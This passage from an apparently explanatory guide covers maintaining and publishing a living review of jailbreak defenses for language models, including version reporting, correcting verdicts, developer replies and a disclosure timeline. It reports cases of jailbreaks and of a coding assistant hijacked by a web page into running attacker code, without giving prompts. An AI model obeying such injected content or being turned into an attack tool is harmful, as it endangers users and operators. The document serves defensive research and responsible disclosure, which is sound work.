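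These routes work best together. The team can post warnings and new verdicts on its website, deposit a copy of the whole record in a repository every month, and submit a full version to a journal once a year. The repository copies protect readers against unannounced changes to the website. The general-purpose repository Zenodo gives each release its own DOI and provides one more that always leads to the newest release.

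Even people who work on living reviews can lose track of versions. In *Feasibility and acceptability of living systematic reviews*, a member of a Cochrane screening team called the descriptions of updates confusing, and an author asked for the latest version to appear first. The website should therefore show the current verdicts first and link to the old ones.

Elliott and colleagues suggest matching the amount of peer review to the size of the change. If a search finds no new studies, the team only updates the search date. New studies that barely affect the results need an editor's check, and a changed conclusion needs rapid but full peer review. In a review of jailbreak defenses, the team should measure the size of a change by its effect on the verdicts, since one break can overturn a verdict while barely changing the average success rate.

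### arXiv's rule on review articles

Computer scientists would normally post a review on arXiv, but since 31 October 2025 its computer science section has required a journal or conference to peer-review and accept review articles and position papers before they are submitted to arXiv, according to its announcement *Attention Authors*. HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications* explains that moderators previously accepted such papers at their own discretion.

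arXiv gave the flood of new papers as its reason. Language models have made papers quick to write, especially those without new results, and the increase was most pronounced in computer science. arXiv complained that many of the reviews were "little more than annotated bibliographies", as 404 Media reported. Authors now have to send proof of acceptance, and without it arXiv will probably reject the paper, according to The Decoder.

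The rule may well keep out weak reviews, but it also removes the main reason to post a living review on arXiv, which is speed. In a study described below, most survey authors had done their research one to two years before official publication. If half of a review's "held" verdicts fail within a year, between half and three-quarters of them would be out of date after a delay that long. Monthly versions would be impractical if each needed a new acceptance, so a team with an accepted review should ask the moderators how they treat later versions.

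The team can avoid arXiv's restrictions on reviews by using another repository. The Stanford Digital Repository, for example, responded to the rule by inviting Stanford's computer scientists to deposit their reviews there and get a DOI immediately. The team can still post a paper about its own re-tests on arXiv, because that is new research. It should check the current rule first, since The Decoder reported that arXiv might extend its restrictions to other fields.

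### What each version has to state

*Methods and guidance on conducting, reporting, publishing, and appraising living systematic reviews* found only six papers with guidance on reporting living reviews. Together they covered 13 of the 27 items on PRISMA, the standard checklist for systematic reviews. Akl and colleagues then developed PRISMA-LSR for living reviews with a panel of 67 reviewers, editors, publishers and others. The table applies PRISMA-LSR's main requirements to an invented version of a jailbreak review.

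| Each version has to state | Example |
|---|---|
| That the review is living, and the version number | "Living review of jailbreak defenses, version 9" |
| The preceding version | Version 8, with its DOI |
| What triggered this version | The team's re-test of Filter F against an automated attacker |
| Dates of the last searches | 1 January 2027 for all sources |
| Changes to the question or methods, with reasons | New wording for one risk-of-bias question, because raters disagreed about the old one |
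| Whether the new methods also apply to older studies | Yes; the team re-rated 14 results |
| Newly included studies | Three, including the re-test |
| Studies whose eligibility changed | One removed after its authors retracted it |
| Other important changes to the results | Filter F against automated attackers: "untested" to "broken" (88 of 200 requests) |
| What the changes mean in practice | Operators shouldn't rely on Filter F alone |
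| Authors and their roles, and funding | One new screener; same funder |
| Whether the review is leaving living mode | No |

If neither the methods nor the results have changed, the team has to state that in the new version too. Between versions, the team posts a status notice saying whether the review is still active and whether newly found studies are being added to the next version. Such a notice would have helped readers of the many living reviews that stopped without warning.

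PRISMA-LSR is for full reports and leaves authors and journals to decide which items apply to shorter ones. This is a large gap because most updates are short. *Tailored PRISMA 2020 flow diagrams for living systematic reviews* counted 279 publications from 76 living reviews, including 138 partial updates and 46 full ones. A monthly update on jailbreak defenses should give at least the version number, the search date, every changed verdict, every new or corrected entry, and a link to the last full version.

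The International AI Safety Report, a survey of AI risks backed by some 30 governments, also adopted short updates. Between its first edition in January 2025 and its second in February 2026, it published two "Key Updates", in October and November 2025, because the field was moving too fast for a yearly report. The second update dealt with technical safeguards. Short updates suit a broad survey because a few experts can revise one urgent topic without reopening everything else. But each update covers only a chosen topic, so a review that people use to choose a defense needs both short updates and a notice beside every outdated conclusion.

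### Credit for the people who maintain a review

*Toward Living Narrative Reviews* (Fok, Siu and Weld, 2025) investigates why computing surveys are so rarely updated. The researchers contacted the people who wrote 128 surveys published one to three years earlier and interviewed the 11 who agreed to take part. Seven were PhD students, and all 11 were based in the United States or Canada. The sample is small and the interviews relied on memory, so the study is better at identifying obstacles than at measuring how common they are.

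The authors agreed that updating was valuable but found continuous updating unmanageable. Universities give little credit for revising a published paper, even a widely cited one. Searching again is hard once the original team has split up, because colleagues no longer pass on papers they come across. A single new paper can force the authors to recalculate statistics, redraw charts and rewrite conclusions. One author said that adding a category had meant going back to every paper.

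Fok and colleagues distinguish updates to a survey's evidence, structure, and interpretation. A living review can make updating the evidence much less work by generating its tables from the record entries, so that correcting one entry corrects every table that uses it. Changing the structure still takes a lot of work. If the team decides in its third year to record the quality of jailbroken answers, someone has to reread the earlier studies. The researchers also found that survey authors rarely write down their judgment calls, which makes it hard for anyone else to take over.

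Even with better software, the people who update a review still need credit for their work. *Establishing a new journal for systematic review products* (2012) describes a plan to encourage authors to submit updates by giving each one its own citation and charging less for short ones. With monthly versions, this would produce 12 publications a year, which a hiring committee might reasonably see as padding. One citable paper a year is better. It should name everyone who did the monthly work, even if they wrote none of the text, using PRISMA-LSR's list of roles as evidence of who did what. People who leave can move from the author list to a list of former contributors, as Elliott and colleagues propose.

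### Correcting a verdict

Garner and colleagues want publishers to keep all earlier versions of a review public. The same should apply to single verdicts. Suppose an independent team spends $6,000 on an automated attack in February 2027 and beats the hypothetical Layered System L on 70 of 200 requests. The record marked the system as "held" against such attackers. The reviewers change the verdict to "broken" but keep the old one, marked like this:

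> Held; moderate certainty. Superseded on 26 February 2027 by "broken". Reason: new evidence (entry 212). The earlier entry contained no known error.

When a verdict changes, the team should record the reason from a short list: new evidence, reviewer error, a retracted or corrected study, a changed product, or a changed method. The reason matters to anyone who relied on the old verdict. If the evidence is new, the earlier judgment may have been sound, although the same attack might have worked all along. If reviewers misread a paper, the team should check their other entries.

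Reviewers also have to look for corrections to studies they have already included, because a search for new papers can miss these corrections. Kim and colleagues plan to look up the trials in their review on journals' websites and in Retraction Watch, a database of withdrawn papers. For preprints, reviewers can compare the current version with the one they used. They should send any correction of their own to everyone who received the original verdict, including people whose software downloads the record automatically.

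### Replies from developers and attackers

Developers should get two weeks to reply to any draft entry, as they do after a re-test. This fits within the four weeks the team allows for revising an entry. The team should publish late replies with their dates, but shouldn't wait for them. Researchers whose attack study gets a poor risk-of-bias rating should get the same chance to reply.

If the developer's reply shows that the testers used the wrong settings, the team corrects the entry or removes it from the verdict. If the developer announces a fix, the team treats the repaired version like any other new version.

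Sometimes a developer accepts the result but not the conclusion. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* that a researcher got Anthropic's coding assistant to run an attacker's code in up to 80% of tries. Anthropic replied that the behavior was working as designed. Reviewers should print this reply beside the result because it may help operators decide how much access to give the assistant, but it doesn't lower the reported success rate. A developer may also deny that a break happened at all. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covers a June 2026 case in which the company argued that a claimed jailbreak of its new model wasn't a real one. Because that kind of denial bears directly on whether the defense failed, reviewers need to examine the outputs themselves.

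The log should give the date of every message and not just the words "no response". *Cross-Model Context Inheritance in Anthropic's Claude*, a researcher's own account of reporting a flaw, has "94 Days of Non-Response" in its title but includes the text of two responses. The researcher may mean that neither response dealt with the flaw, rather than that no one replied.

In 2025, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues proposed that machine learning conferences set up a "refutations and critiques" track, where referees would assess papers that challenge earlier ones. This would help reviewers of jailbreak defenses, because a study that only corrects a success rate or fails to reproduce a break is hard to publish now. The track would also give such work some academic credit. But yearly conferences are too infrequent to give timely warnings, so reviewers would still have to act on preprints.

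### Does a public record help attackers?

An attacker can use a current list of weak defenses to choose targets. How much the list helps depends on how hard the products are to test. Suppose 3 of 10 products are weak and an attacker tries them in random order. The attacker needs 2.75 tries (11/4) on average to find a weak one, so the list saves 1.75 failed tries. That is less than 20 minutes of work if each try takes 10 minutes, or about 12 hours if each takes an expert seven hours.

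There are good reasons to publish results even when they could help attackers. Operators can't replace a defense they don't know is broken, and withholding a product's name usually hurts them more than publishing it helps attackers. A developer who can keep a break secret also has less reason to fix it. Much of the information is already public. Promptfoo's *Language Model Security Database*, a catalogue of published weaknesses, listed 985 findings in September 2026.

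The main argument for delaying publication is that an attacker can use a working method the same day, while an operator may need weeks to change a product. Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, also reports that a Russian-speaking hacker built a commercial attack tool on jailbroken Claude models. Once a method is in such a tool, customers don't need any skill at jailbreaking.

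Both sides borrow from software security, where researchers usually report a flaw privately and publish it later. Anthropic endorses this practice for software flaws in the document introducing its 2026 draft scale for jailbreak severity. Yet one of the scale's four scores depends on how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. Publishing a method can therefore raise the jailbreak's severity rating.

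These positions are compatible, because publishing a flaw helps most when somebody can fix it. A software company can often repair a faulty line of code completely. A jailbreak may exploit a general behavior of the model, so blocking one wording can leave others that still work. If people have downloaded the model, the developer can't repair their copies at all. Reviewers therefore have a reason to withhold a jailbreak method for longer than a software researcher would, but this isn't a reason to withhold their verdict on the defense.

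### A report marked "resolved"

Private reporting only works if companies act on the reports. The CERT Coordination Center, an organization at Carnegie Mellon University that handles reports of security flaws, told most of the affected companies about two jailbreaks on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. It published its notice, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), on 25 April, so the companies had between 17 and 50 days to respond. The notice lists seven companies and shows a statement only from DeepSeek. It also says that various companies supplied statements and changed their services, which is hard to reconcile with the list.

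One of the jailbreaks came from the researcher David Kuszmar. His July article in IEEE Spectrum, *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (Kuszmar, 2026), described several weaknesses that worked on nearly all major models and called for slower deployment and more transparency. According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), published on 5 December, he disclosed two that worked on Claude, and Anthropic marked them "resolved". A few days before the company's stock market listing, he retried one of them, the jailbreak in the 2025 notice, with exactly the same prompts. He says it still worked and that his emails went unanswered. Anthropic doesn't appear to have answered this claim publicly.

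If the account is right, the flaw was open about a year and a half after the notice. Anthropic may never have fixed it, or may have fixed it on an older model and lost the fix in a newer one. "Resolved" may also have meant only that someone had closed the report. Reviewers would need the model versions, the number of attempts and the outputs to tell these explanations apart. Because the claim comes from a named researcher and is easy to test, they should post a warning, ask both sides for their records, and watch Kuszmar repeat the attempt.

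Reviewers shouldn't accept the label "resolved" as evidence that a flaw has been fixed. They should record it as fixed only after someone has repeated the attack and tried variations of it, and they should name the model version tested.

### A rule for disclosure

Researchers were already separating results from methods in 2023. *Jailbroken* (2023) reported that safety training failed, but its authors told OpenAI and Anthropic first and left out the prompts for the strongest attacks. A review team can follow the same principle with fixed dates:

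| Time after the team confirms a break | Action |
|---|---|
| Same day | Send the developer the full details and the dates below |
| 3 working days | Post a warning that names the defense and the class of attacker |
| 2 weeks | Deadline for the developer's reply |
| 4 weeks | Publish the verdict and the reply, whether or not a fix exists |
| 3 months | Repeat the attack and publish whether it still works |

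The published entry has the usual fields and names the broad class of attack. It leaves out prompts, attack code, harmful outputs and any setting that would let a reader rebuild the attack. The team doesn't release these details even if a deadline passes without a fix, because the method is no safer to publish than before.

If the attack is already public, the team still contacts the developer but has no reason to hold back the verdict. If nobody else knows about a break and it gives real help with weapons capable of killing many people, the team can postpone the warning until the four-week date. It can extend that date once, by up to a month, if the developer is working on a fix. The team should record the extension and later publish the reason. Without a limit, a developer could keep a bad verdict out of the record indefinitely by repeatedly saying that a fix was nearly finished.

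Withholding details makes the team's work harder to check. The team can let two outside experts read the logs under a confidentiality agreement and name those experts in the entry. It can also publish a cryptographic hash of the logs, a short code that changes if anyone alters the files. The hash doesn't prove that the attack worked, but it lets the team show in a later dispute that the logs haven't changed since it published the verdict.
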